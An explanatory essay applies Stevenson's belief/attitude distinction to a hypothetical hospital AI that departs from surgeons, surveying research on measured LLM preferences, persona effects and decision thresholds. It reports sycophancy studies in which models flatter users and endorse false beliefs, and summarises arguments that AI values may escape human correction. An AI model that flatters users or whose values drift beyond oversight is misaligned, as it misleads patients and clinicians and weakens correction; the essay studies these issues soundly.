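# Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude when an AI departs from expert opinion

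## What is the difference between disagreeing in belief and disagreeing in attitude?

People can disagree because they hold incompatible beliefs, or because they want incompatible things. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson (1908–1979) built his account of moral argument on that distinction. In *Ethics and Language* (1944, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*), he used a game of chess to show how a belief differs from a want. An onlooker sees an expert open weakly against a novice. The expert may believe the move is strong, or he may know it is weak and play it out of charity to his opponent. The onlooker can imagine the expert's beliefs about the opening staying fixed while his desire to win comes and goes, or the desire staying fixed while the beliefs change. Either change would make him play the opening on some days and avoid it on others.

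Now put an AI model in the expert's place. Imagine a hospital that takes advice on treatment from such a model, and a patient for whom the model recommends against an operation that nearly every surgeon in the field would recommend. Call this a divergence: the model's conclusion differs from the one that most relevant experts reach on the same question, and the word leaves open who is right. The surgeons are now in the onlooker's position. Perhaps the model's estimate of the chance that the operation works is lower than theirs. Perhaps its estimate is the same and it gives more weight to the months of painful recovery. (Whether a machine has beliefs or wants in the full sense is a further question. Here the words need mean no more than the estimates and weightings that would explain the output.)

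If their estimates differ, the model and the surgeons disagree about a factual premise, one about what is, will be or would be the case. If they weigh the outcomes differently, they disagree about a value premise, which concerns what is desirable or how much one outcome matters against another. The hospital would have to respond differently in each case, because more trial data could settle the dispute about the estimate but might not help at all with the dispute about how to weigh the recovery.

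### The two definitions

Stevenson distinguished the two kinds of disagreement in a 1941 essay, reprinted in *Facts and Values* (1963). Two people disagree in belief when one believes a proposition, the other believes something incompatible with it, and neither is content to leave the other's belief unchallenged. Doctors who trace an illness to different causes disagree in this way, and so do two friends who remember different dates for their last meeting. Two people disagree in attitude when one favours something, the other disfavours it or favours it less, and neither is content to leave the other's attitude as it is. An "attitude" is any psychological disposition to be for or against something, including love, hate and mild approval.

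Stevenson's stock example is two men who plan to have dinner together. In the version in *Ethics and Language*, one wants a restaurant with music and the other wants a quiet one. They may agree on all the facts, including which restaurants have music. The dispute ends when they both want to go to the same place. In another example from the book, John and his mother agree that football is dangerous, but she doesn't want him to play and he wants to play anyway.

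Stevenson also gives a shorter formula, that opposed beliefs cannot both be true and opposed attitudes cannot both be satisfied. This doesn't quite match the longer definition, under which A and B disagree in attitude even if B just favours the thing less than A does. Two surgeons who both favour an operation, one keenly and the other mildly, can both be satisfied as long as operating doesn't mean giving up something else they care about. Their attitudes conflict only when there is a tradeoff, such as a long recovery that the keen surgeon would accept on the patient's behalf and the mild one wouldn't. Most recommendations do involve tradeoffs, so a value premise has to cover how much one outcome matters against another as well as what is good or bad.

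Disagreement in attitude is easy to confuse with disagreement about attitudes. Mr. A believes that most voters will favour a proposed tax, and Mr. B believes that they won't. A and B disagree in belief about other people's attitudes, but they may both loathe the tax themselves. As Stevenson remarks, people can have opposed beliefs about head colds without having opposed head colds. He was criticising earlier philosophers, including Hume, whose theories stress attitudes but treat a dispute about what is good as one about a psychological fact. On such a theory, a good enough survey could settle the dispute, and the conflict between the disputants' own attitudes is left out.

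The same confusion can arise over the hospital's model. Its recommendation may rest on a prediction that most patients would refuse the operation once they understood what recovery involves, while the surgeons expect most patients to consent. This dispute is about what patients value, but it is still factual, and the hospital could largely settle it by asking patients.

### Disagreeing without arguing

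Both of Stevenson's definitions require that neither party be content to let the other's belief or attitude stand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Ridge objected to this requirement in 2013 because two people can disagree, in belief or in attitude, without either knowing that the other exists. In that case, neither has any motive to change the other's mind. Ridge therefore distinguished Stevenson's own account from what he called a Stevensonian view, which requires only that the beliefs or attitudes be incompatible. Later philosophers have mostly worked with the Stevensonian view.

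The encyclopedia's reply in defense of Stevenson uses Herman Cappelen and John Hawthorne's (2009) distinction between disagreement as a state and disagreement as an activity. Two strangers with incompatible beliefs are in a state of disagreement even when they aren't having a disagreement with each other. On this reading, Stevenson knew the difference and wrote about the activity because he wanted to understand how people deal with moral problems together.

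Stevenson's text gives some support to each side. Early in *Ethics and Language* he wrote that people who merely differ, with no sufficient motive for making their attitudes alike, neither agree nor disagree. Read literally, this is the view Ridge rejects. But about a hundred pages later he described people who are too timid, too aloof or too short of time to make an issue of their differences. He added that when a society needs concerted action, they acquire many motives for turning their "disagreement in attitude" into agreement. This implies that they already disagreed before anyone argued. The reply is probably right about what he meant, and the earlier passage is just badly worded.

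Two parties disagree in belief when they hold beliefs that cannot both be true, and in attitude when they have wants, plans or approvals that cannot all be satisfied. These definitions describe disagreement as a state rather than an activity, which is enough for comparing an AI model with experts. The surgeons may have written their guideline years before anyone trained the model, and nobody has to decide whether software can be discontented with a surgeon's opinion. The activity begins when a surgeon questions the model's recommendation and the model generates an explanation in response. Stevenson's account of how such arguments run then becomes useful. He thought each side was often ready to revise its own aims in light of what the other brings up, and he did not see these arguments as contests.

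### How attitudes govern a dispute

Moral disputes usually contain both kinds of disagreement. Stevenson gives the example of a union representative who urges that a company's workers should get higher wages and a company representative who replies that they should get no more than they do now. The two disagree in attitude, since one is for the raise and the other against it. They may also disagree in belief about how far the cost of living has risen, how much the workers suffer on present pay, how much the company earns, and whether it could pay more and still make a profit. *Reasons and Persuasion* (Satris, 1987) distinguishes the two kinds by whether a dispute calls beliefs or attitudes into question, and the wage dispute does both.

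Stevenson nevertheless gave attitudes the leading role, for two reasons. The first is that a belief is relevant to the argument only if it might change someone's attitude. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will reply that this is true but beside the point. Wages under such different circumstances are unlikely to change what either side now favours, whereas the cost of living might well do so. Attitudes often depend on beliefs in this way, as when a child stops wanting to touch a live coal once she believes it will burn her.

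The second ground concerns how disputes end. If the company comes to favor the higher wage while still rejecting the union's figures on living costs, the union will stop arguing about the figures, at least until the next negotiation. But if the two sides agree on every fact that either has raised and the company still opposes the increase, neither will consider the dispute settled. They may look for more facts, play on each other's emotions, accept arbitration because both prefer a bad ruling to a stalemate (itself an agreement in attitude), or give up on a peaceful settlement.

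*Ethics and Language* supports this with an odder case. A man says he is convinced that he acted wrongly, but the conviction only makes him more eager to do the same thing again. His critics would hardly accept this as agreement, because they were trying to make him disapprove of his action and he doesn't.

Stevenson therefore concludes that science can resolve disputes about value only indirectly, by bringing people to the same beliefs. Whether they then come to share attitudes depends on their psychology, and usually nobody knows at the start of an argument whether they will. It is at least logically possible for two people to share all their beliefs and still disagree in attitude.

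The wage dispute suits Stevenson's thesis rather well because the two parties have opposed interests and firm positions. He conceded that in many other cases people hold their attitudes loosely, have altruistic ones, and are as keen to redirect their own as anyone else's. He later regretted saying so little about the person who deliberates alone, whom he had treated as disagreeing with himself. A surgeon who consults a model is more like that person than like a union negotiator, but the point about relevance still applies. Twenty-year survival figures bear on the choice only if the patient, the surgeon or the model gives weight to the distant future. Otherwise they are as irrelevant as the wage level of fifty years ago is to the wage dispute. So nobody can list all the facts in dispute between a model and the experts without some idea of what each side cares about.

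Stevenson also claimed that moral judgments consist at least partly of attitudes. Philosophers who take such judgments to be straightforwardly true or false deny this, but we can use the distinction without settling the dispute. Tersman (2021), in *Moral Disagreement*, notes that all sides can accept that moral disputes typically come with clashing desires and often arise from conflicting beliefs about non-moral facts.

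### Reasons and persuasion

If attitudes govern the dispute, then a reason is, roughly as Stevenson defined it, any statement about a matter of fact that a speaker considers likely to alter attitudes. It need not be a good reason, and the hearer need not accept it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates two ways a reason can work. Smith calls a certain policy good but opposes any policy that burdens poor people heavily and rich people very little. Jones points out that this policy does exactly that. If Smith believed otherwise, Jones's statement contradicts that belief, and Smith must revise something to stay consistent. If Smith had never thought about the policy's effects, Jones's statement contradicts no earlier belief. Smith may still turn against the policy on learning the fact, but the link between the fact and the attitude is then psychological.

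Richard Brandt, a colleague of Stevenson's, thought that this counted far too many considerations as ethically relevant. If a man turns against socialized medicine because he would lose his place in his favourite club by approving of it, Brandt objected, Stevenson's account makes that reason as relevant as any other that might have moved him, though most people would call it plainly irrelevant. Stevenson answered that to call a reason irrelevant is to say that it ought not to influence the man's judgment, which is itself a moral judgment. He was happy for people to make such judgments, but he left them out of his account because his job was to describe how moral argument proceeds.

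The answer shows that Stevenson was not inconsistent, but he never explained in any detail what people are judging when they judge a reason to be a good one. Anyone who compares a model's reasons with those of experts will face this problem. "The insurer will make trouble if you operate" might sway a surgeon more reliably than any survival figure. It counts as a reason in Stevenson's sense, but it has no bearing on whether the operation would help the patient. An explanation's success in changing an expert's mind is therefore weak evidence that the explanation was good.

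Stevenson distinguished rational methods of changing attitudes, which offer reasons, from persuasion, which uses emotionally charged words, metaphor, tone of voice, rhythm or repetition instead of supplying facts. He also counted the redefinition of prized words such as "culture" as persuasion. If everyone already believes that a woman acted in spite of her fear, a speaker who calls her courageous tells them little new about what she did but invites them to admire her. Similarly, if Smith says that Jones did the right thing and, when asked why, replies that Jones did his duty, Smith has expressed approval again without giving the fact the listener wanted.

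Stevenson's term for these methods, "nonrational", describes how they work and is not a criticism. Martin Luther King's repetition of "I have a dream" is persuasion in this sense, and Stevenson believed that moral reform depends heavily on such methods, for good or ill.

Real speech mixes statements of fact with expressions of attitude, and so will the text a model generates for a surgeon. "One patient in twenty has a stroke during this operation" states a fact. "Operating would be gambling with her life" adds little to that fact beyond encouraging the surgeon to disapprove. A surgeon who changes his mind after reading both may not be able to tell which sentence persuaded him. If it was the first, he and the model had disagreed in belief, and the new figure resolved the disagreement. If it was the second, his attitude has changed, but his estimate of the risk may be the same as before.

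### What experts agree on

An expert consensus on a question exists when most people with the relevant training and evidence reach the same conclusion. They don't need to have met or argued. On Stevenson's account, agreement requires only that people's beliefs or attitudes converge, and nobody needs a motive to change anyone else's.

Whether experts agree only in belief or also in attitude depends on the question they have answered. Doctors agree in belief when they agree about what causes an illness, or about how many patients survive five years after an operation. They may also agree that patients of a certain kind should have the operation, but that consensus includes shared values. If common beliefs don't guarantee common attitudes, then agreed survival figures alone can't explain why the surgeons all favour operating. They must also weigh longer life against pain, risk and expense in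 ways that lead them to the same choice.

It is harder to say how closely the surgeons' weightings match. Just as the company in the wage dispute could come to favour the raise while still rejecting the union's figures, surgeons can make the same recommendation for different reasons. One may be optimistic about the operation but rather worried about the recovery, while another may doubt the operation but not worry about the recovery. From outside, their consensus looks the same as agreement about everything.

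The word "relevant" in the definition is also harder to apply when a question involves values. Surgeons are clearly relevant experts on whether an operation prolongs life. It is much less clear that their training makes them experts on whether a given patient should accept three months of pain for a better chance of two more years. So a model that departs from a medical guideline may have a fact wrong, but the departure alone doesn't prove it. A critic who says the model contradicts the science may have shown only that it contradicts how surgeons weigh benefits and harms.

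The distinction also matters in arguments about the risks of advanced AI, because events correct false beliefs in a way that they don't correct values. The earliest clear statement of this appears to be Eliezer Yudkowsky's, in item 21 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of advanced AI. A system with a wrong belief makes wrong predictions, reality "hits back", and training repairs the fault. A system with the wrong values may behave well in every case its trainers test and badly only in cases they never tried, so nothing hits back in time. Nate Soares adds in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that many kinds of training lead capable systems towards the same accurate ways of thinking, but what a system aims at is a "free parameter". Both men rely on the example of human evolution, in which selection for reproduction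 produced a species that invented contraception. That is a single case, and Soares grants that people who foresee the difficulty can train more carefully than natural selection did. A forum comment, *Why would we expect the first thing to be so hard*, objects more directly that if trainers reward the right choices in half of all the examples, training will penalize wrong preferences just as it penalizes false beliefs. The commenter anticipates the reply that this works only while people can judge what the system does. Once its reasoning is beyond them, events will still correct its forecasts, but nobody will be able to correct its preferences. On this version of the argument, beliefs and values differ in where the correction comes from. If the hospital's model underestimates the operation, the survival of patients who have it will eventually expose the error, but survival figures can't show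 that the model gives too much weight to a painful recovery, so somebody has to notice and object.

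## Does the distinction depend on a theory of ethics or of machine minds?

The claim that events correct false beliefs but not bad values assumes that values aren't beliefs. Many moral philosophers reject that assumption. They think that "two more years aren't worth three months of pain" is true or false, just as a survival figure is, even though no survival figure could settle which. If they are right, a model's unusual values may be mistaken, or they may reflect a truth that the surgeons missed. What Stevenson called disagreement in attitude would then be a disagreement in belief about values.

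### Value disputes as disputes in belief

Philosophers call this view cognitivism. Tersman illustrates it with Jane, who thinks eating meat is wrong, and Eric, who denies it. Moral realists believe there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks. On their view, Jane and Eric have beliefs that cannot both be true, just as they would if they disagreed about whether the Earth is older than four thousand years.

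Realists have to explain why moral disputes last when so many scientific ones end, and Tersman collects several of their explanations. People who differ over the death penalty may have different beliefs about its effects. Self-interest makes people resist moral views that would condemn what they want to do. Many people have never thought systematically about their views, and Derek Parfit thought secular moral reasoning was too young for anyone to give up on agreement. The point about self-interest fits the surgeons fairly well, since they are paid to operate and so have some motive to think a hard recovery is worth it. The model earns no fee, but it learned about pain from text written by people with biases of their own, so a realist can't tell from the divergence alone which side has made the moral mistake.

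This objection doesn't remove the distinction between factual and value premises, because that distinction depends on what a premise is about. "Pain of this kind matters more than the surgeons think" is still a value premise if it is true, because it is about how much an outcome matters. The realist adds that two parties who disagree in attitude over such a premise also disagree in belief.

Not every cognitivist can say this. A simple subjectivist thinks that "operating would be wrong" just reports the speaker's disapproval, so the model's report and the surgeons' could both be true. G. E. Moore thought this was a good reason to reject subjectivism, since the parties plainly disagree. As Tersman explains, some relativists respond by treating moral standards as attitudes and moral disputes as clashes between them. These relativists are still cognitivists, but they need Stevenson's notion of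 disagreement in attitude to explain what the dispute is.

### The non-cognitivist answer

Non-cognitivists such as Stevenson hold that a moral conviction is at least partly an attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several of his arguments. First, he argued that goodness has a kind of "magnetism". Anyone who recognises something as good thereby becomes more inclined to act in its favour, which a mere belief wouldn't guarantee. Second, he thought that differences in temperament, social needs and group pressure explain moral differences between societies more directly if the moral differences are in attitude. Third, he adapted an argument of Moore's. If "good" just meant "promotes survival", only facts about survival could bear on whether something is good, but people can sensibly treat many other kinds of fact as relevant.

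The magnetism argument matters most for an AI model. Suppose a model writes a paragraph on why the operation would be wrong and then books it through the hospital's calendar. Stevenson would doubt that the model had judged the operation wrong. A cognitivist who rejects magnetism can say that the model did judge it wrong, but that the judgment had no effect on its actions.

Non-cognitivists still have to explain why a clash of attitudes is a disagreement. Two passengers who both want the last seat on a train can't both get what they want, but they needn't disagree about anything. Allan Gibbard, who built on Stevenson's account, avoids this difficulty in *Thinking How to Live* (2003) by replacing wants with plans. For Gibbard, to think that refusing the operation is the thing to do in this patient's position is to plan to refuse it if one were in that position. Two parties disagree in plan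 when they have incompatible plans for the same position. Each passenger can agree that grabbing the seat is the thing to do in the other's place, so they don't disagree in plan. The model and the surgeons do disagree, because their plans for the patient's position are incompatible. These plans can conflict even though neither party will ever be that patient, because a plan can cover a position the planner will never occupy.

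A non-cognitivist can therefore still call the model's weighting wrong. In doing so, he expresses his own attitude or plan rather than claiming that the model failed to account for some further fact.

### One divergence on each view

Suppose the surgeons and the model agree on the medical facts. Eight patients in ten survive the operation, the survivors gain two years, and recovery means three months of severe pain. The surgeons recommend operating and the model doesn't. A realist will say that at most one side is right about whether the two years are worth the pain, and that the hospital should study the model's argument much as it would an odd laboratory result. A non-cognitivist will say that the hospital may already have all the relevant facts but still has to decide whose weighting should govern this patient's care. A relativist will ask whose standards "worth" refers to.

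In practice, all three would probably advise the hospital to make sure that the model and the surgeons really agree on the facts, and then to ask the patient. They can also agree, at a minimum, that the model and the surgeons are disposed to pursue different outcomes given the same estimates. A non-cognitivist needs no further account of the dispute, though a realist can add that a false moral belief lies behind one of the dispositions.

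The minimal reading leaves out moral beliefs that have no influence on what anyone does. If a model wrote eloquent essays against the operation but recommended it every time, it would count as agreeing with the surgeons under the minimal reading. That is acceptable to somebody who has to act on the recommendations, but it may not be to a philosopher who wants to know what the model "really thinks" about morality.

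How often the choice of theory matters depends on how many value disputes would survive full information and careful thought. Tersman calls such disputes radical, and there is little evidence of them among humans. In 1954 Brandt reported differences in basic moral attitudes between the Hopi and white Americans that he couldn't trace to other beliefs. More recently, John Doris and colleagues pointed to the "culture of honor" in the American South, which permits harsh responses to minor insults, as a likely example. They called their conclusion tentative, and critics reply that nobody has shown that the difference would survive systematic reflection. If radical disputes are rare, better information and more thought would end most value disputes, whichever theory of their nature is right.

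### Attitudes without a theory of consciousness

The minimal reading is framed in terms of what a party is disposed to pursue, and Stevenson had a theory of dispositions. His example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts it, is coffee's power to stimulate. The stimulus is the amount someone drinks, and the response is a change in alertness. The response also depends on attendant circumstances, such as how tired the drinker is, and on a basis, the coffee's chemistry. Stevenson wrote that someone who specifies all these and how they vary together has "said all about the disposition that there is to say". He analysed attitudes in the same way, with helping or hindering the attitude's object as the response, and he took beliefs to be complex dispositions too.

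Stevenson was writing about people, but this scheme can also describe a language model. The stimulus is a question, the response is the text the model generates, the basis is the network that training produced, and the attendant circumstances include the question's wording and any role the prompt assigns. A hospital can therefore ask whether the model is disposed to avoid painful recoveries without asking whether it feels anything. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, entertains the idea that Claude might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status". Either would bear on how people should treat the model, but they can compare its weightings with the surgeons' without settling whether it has either.

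The scheme does require attitudes to be somewhat constant. Coffee is a stimulant even though it doesn't always wake people up, because the failures follow a pattern, and the same applies to attitudes. If a model's choices between pain and survival varied with every trivial change in the question, there would be no attitude to disagree with. Whether they vary that much is an empirical question that researchers have debated since early 2025.

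### Evidence for stable preferences

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked which the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and swapped the order of the options so that a habit of answering "A" would cancel out.

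They then looked for utilities, numbers for how much each outcome is worth to the model, that would reproduce the choices. Because models don't always answer the same question the same way, they used a Thurstonian model, in which each outcome's utility varies around an average. Let $d$ be the average utility of $x$ minus that of $y$, and let $s^2$ be the sum of their variances. The model then picks $x$ over $y$ with probability $\Phi(d/s)$, where $\Phi$, the cumulative normal curve, converts $d/s$ into a number between 0 and 1. If the averages are equal, the model should pick each option half the time. If they differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, it should pick the one with the higher average about 84% of the time. If the choices had no consistent order, no set of utilities would fit them well.

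Utility functions fitted the larger models' choices well, and the fit improved with scale. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a preference cycle, in which a model picks $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$, and $z$ over $x$. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Some fitted values were ones that no developer would have chosen. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

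To test whether wording mattered, the researchers translated the questions into seven languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, relabelled the options and placed the question inside long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini barely changed. This is good evidence that the fitted utilities don't depend on one particular wording. But every version of the test forced the model to pick one of two options.

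### What happens when a model may decline to choose

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) changed that feature in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries, first on a four-point scale with no middle option and then on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale, roughly as Mazeika's group had reported, but answered "no preference" for every pair on the five-point scale.

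They also found that, across five models and 180 opinion-survey questions, reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of the full text of an answer, often moved the results by more than the typical difference between countries. In a simulated hiring task, ratings of cover letters depended on whether the prompt cast the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The shift was largest for letters that differed in whether they stressed the long or the short term, which is worrying because a hospital would want to know something similar about its model.

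Mazeika and colleagues had already argued that order effects express indifference. On their account, a model picks "A" whichever outcome is listed there because the format gives it no other way to show that it is indifferent. Their evidence is that averaging over both orders makes the utilities fit the choices much better. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because averaging would remove a meaningless bias towards the letter A just as effectively.

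The "no preference" answers are also hard to interpret. GPT-4o may have been indifferent, and the forced choice may have created a preference. Or training may have taught it to give the respectable answer whenever one is available. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny favouring one country's people when asked directly. On a dispositional account, we don't have to decide which answer was sincere. GPT-4o was disposed to rank the countries when it had to and to decline when it could, and a full description of its attitude would include both dispositions. Surgeons eventually have to decide whether to operate, so the forced choice isn't artificial for them. Still, a preference that disappears when the model is allowed to decline is probably weak.

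Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. They compared how each model ranked the values in the abstract with the ranking implied by its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, they did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Dropping those neutral answers made the abstract rankings a much better guide to forced choices in the dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. So the definite answers models give when neutral ones are allowed do partly predict their choices. But when the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Part of that fall comes from the method, because the researchers discarded the neutral answers and sometimes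 had little left to rank.

### Preferences that don't motivate

A further question is whether these preferences affect a model's behavior outside a questionnaire. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) first repeated the utility measurements on seven newer models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, so the original result was not limited to older systems.

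The next experiment used the preferred outcomes as rewards. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition, and the prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. The model had ranked that outcome high in one version and low in the other. Other models judged the entries without knowing which version each came from. They preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

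The test could detect a difference. When the prompt urged the model to do well, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. When the prize would fund something plainly harmful, the work got worse and won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no prize attached, so at least some evaluations affected the writing.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices don't show that a model has goals that motivate it elsewhere. That seems right, but equally good work across tasks doesn't show that a model lacks preferences either. A conscientious surgeon operates equally well on patients he likes and patients he doesn't. Because developers train models to do good work on request, a reward may have little room to improve it. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a finding more relevant to hospitals. Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences showed up in the advice they gave about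 donations and in what they refused to do, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. A treatment recommendation is also advice, so a model's weighting of pain against survival could affect what it recommends without affecting how carefully it reads the scans.

### Whose attitude is it?

Even a stable preference in a model's output may not be the model's own. It may come from the developer who trained the model, from a role assigned in the prompt, or from the user the output is tailored to please.

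The role a model is given can greatly change the values it expresses. When Mazeika and colleagues had one Llama model answer as various American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and at 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. No one would attribute all three sets of values to the model itself. If a hospital's software supplier has written "you are a cautious adviser" into the prompt, the recommendation against operating may express the supplier's caution.

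A model's values may depend on the role it is playing. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two open models choose between pairs of tasks, fitted utilities to the choices, and found a direction in the models' internal activity that predicted those utilities. In one of the models, Gemma-3-27B, adding or subtracting activity along this direction moved the chance of choosing a given task from about 1% to about 99%. When they gave Gemma an "evil" persona, its preferences ran slightly against those of the default assistant (a correlation of −0.146). But the direction found in the assistant still predicted the evil persona's preferences to some extent (a correlation of 0.243), and changing activity along it still controlled which tasks the persona chose.

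So the personas seem to share part of the mechanism by which the network represents options as good or bad, although they don't agree on which options are good. Gilg and colleagues also looked for a common core of preferences towards which all the personas were drawn, as one might expect if a single agent played all of them. They found no clear sign of such a core. If that holds for other models, "the model's own attitude" may mean little more than the attitude of its default persona.

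The developer does much to shape that default, because training can alter preferences directly. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small Llama model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on questions it hadn't seen in training rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Training can also give a model attitudes that nobody chose. The same researchers found that as models get larger, the utilities of models from different companies become more similar, and they suspect this is because the models' training text overlaps. Preferences that were neither prompted nor intended by a developer are the ones that can best be called the model's own.

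A model's attitudes can also come from the user. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, describes work by Sharma and colleagues on five older models and on the human ratings that developers use in training. Answers that matched a user's stated view often got higher ratings, and optimising for those ratings could make models less truthful. The review also covers a later study in which Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to be warmer. The models then made more factual errors and agreed with more false beliefs, although their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. Sycophancy can therefore distort both kinds of premise. If a surgeon mentions that he is keen to operate, the model may give a more optimistic survival estimate and treat the recovery as less of a burden, even though nothing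 about the patient has changed.

A hospital can try to separate these sources by changing one thing at a time. It can give the AI the same case with the role removed, and again with the surgeon's opinion left out or reversed. If the recommendation changes, the attitude came at least partly from the role or the user, and the hospital can address it by rewriting the prompt. If the recommendation stays the same, the attitude more likely came from training, and the remaining question is whether the developer intended it.

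### What developers ask of their models

Developers now publish documents that help with that last question. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour in *Claude's Constitution*, and say that the text plays a crucial part in training. OpenAI's counterpart is its Model Spec, which the company describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as a formal framework for model behaviour.

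OpenAI and Anthropic deal with values rather differently. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which a model prioritizes instructions from OpenAI, then from the developer who builds a product on the model, then from the user. Most of the spec consists of guidelines that developers and users can override within limits OpenAI sets. Anthropic's constitution relies more on describing a character and giving reasons for it, because Anthropic thinks that explaining its intentions makes training more likely to produce good values.

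The OpenAI rules that apply when a model differs from experts on a matter of fact come under the heading "Seek the truth together". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the spec, lists "Do not lie" and "Assume an objective point of view" among the rules. If a model puts the chance of surviving an operation at 60% and the surgeons put it at 80%, the model would break the rule against lying by presenting their figure as its own estimate. That rule doesn't settle how far the model should have moved its estimate towards theirs, which depends on how good the surgeons' evidence is.

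Unusual moral conclusions are harder to handle by rule. The same commentary lists a rule that the model should present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. For the operation, this rule would favour explaining how different patients might weigh the pain rather than giving a verdict. The chain of command also gives the hospital some control, since it could instruct the model to use weightings from its own patients. The model's recommendation would then express those patients' attitudes, whatever its default was.

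The hospital could compare an unusual moral conclusion from Claude with the values the constitution describes. A mismatch wouldn't be very surprising, since Anthropic concedes that training is difficult and that Claude's outputs might not always fit the document. But a match would show only that the developer intended the attitude. A realist would still want to know whether the conclusion was true, and the patient might still weigh the three months of pain differently.

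## How can a recommendation be split into probabilities and values?

The patient in the last example might weigh three months of pain differently from both the surgeons and the model. Decision analysis expresses that weighting as a number. An analyst lists the options and their possible outcomes, then gives each outcome a probability and a utility (how much somebody values it). An option's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities, and the analyst recommends the option with the highest expected utility. Medical researchers have worked on the method since the 1950s, although *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) notes that many practising clinicians don't know it.

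### Expected utility

Eight in ten patients survive the operation, and recovery involves three months of severe pain. Suppose the patient would live for three years without the operation and five years if the patient survives it. If we measure utility in years of good health and count death during the operation as zero, the only value we still need to set is how bad the pain is.

If the pain is as bad for her as losing half a year, the operation's expected utility is 0.8 × (5 − 0.5) = 3.6. That is more than the three years she would have without it, so she should have the operation. If the pain is as bad as losing a year and a half, the expected utility is 0.8 × (5 − 1.5) = 2.8, and she should refuse. The two options are equally good if the pain is as bad as losing a year and a quarter.

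A lower estimate of survival can also make refusing the better choice. If the pain again counts as a loss of half a year but only six patients in ten survive, the expected utility of operating is 0.6 × 4.5 = 2.7, which is lower than that of refusing. A model that recommends against operating could therefore disagree with the surgeons about the 0.8 probability of survival or about the half-year assigned to the pain, which are separate inputs to the calculation.

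The probabilities have to be about what would happen if the doctor gave the treatment, which is a causal question. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, illustrates this with statins, which lower cholesterol. If the patients who go without statins are sicker to begin with, they will have more strokes than the patients who take them, even if the drug does nothing. A model or physician who takes the benefit of statins directly from hospital records could therefore get the factual premise wrong even if they copy every number correctly.

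Weisenthal also warns against assuming that a chatbot does this kind of calculation. A system that learned to imitate clinicians' notes would recommend what clinicians usually recommend, possibly without considering the patient's utility. Analysts can still use decision analysis to identify which probabilities and utilities would justify the recommendation. Working out those numbers from the recommendations alone is harder and may not be possible.

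### The threshold for treating a patient

Physicians often have to decide whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. In 1975 two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, reduced this kind of decision to a single number. They assumed that no further test is available and that the physician must either treat or not.

Let $p$ be the probability that the patient has the disease. Let $B$ be the benefit of treating a sick patient, meaning the utility of being sick and treated minus the utility of being sick and untreated. Let $C$ be the harm of treating a well patient, meaning the utility of being well and untreated minus the utility of being well and treated. Compared with doing nothing, treatment gains $B$ with probability $p$ and loses $C$ with probability $1-p$. It is the better option when

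$$pB > (1-p)C.$$

The two sides are equal at the decision threshold:

$$p^* = \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

A physician who maximises expected utility treats when $p$ is above $p^*$ and withholds treatment when it is below. If the benefit of treating a sick patient is nine times the harm of treating a well one, the threshold is 1/(9 + 1), or 0.10. If the benefit is three times the harm, the threshold is 0.25. The threshold depends only on the ratio of $B$ to $C$, so two physicians can disagree about how bad both the disease and the drug are and still have the same threshold.

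Pauker and Kassirer later added the option of a further test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives one threshold below which the physician should neither test nor treat, and a higher one above which he should treat without testing. The test is worth its risks between the two thresholds.

It's tempting to treat $p$ as the factual part of the decision and $p^*$ as the value part. But the threshold contains facts too, as Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, make clear by breaking it down further. In slightly simplified notation, their formula is

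$$p^* = \frac{v\,h}{r\,m}.$$

Here $h$ is the chance that the treatment causes serious harm, $m$ is the chance that an untreated sick patient comes to serious harm from the disease, and $r$ is the fraction of that harm the treatment prevents. All three are matters of fact. The only value is $v$, which measures how bad the treatment's harm is compared with the disease's.

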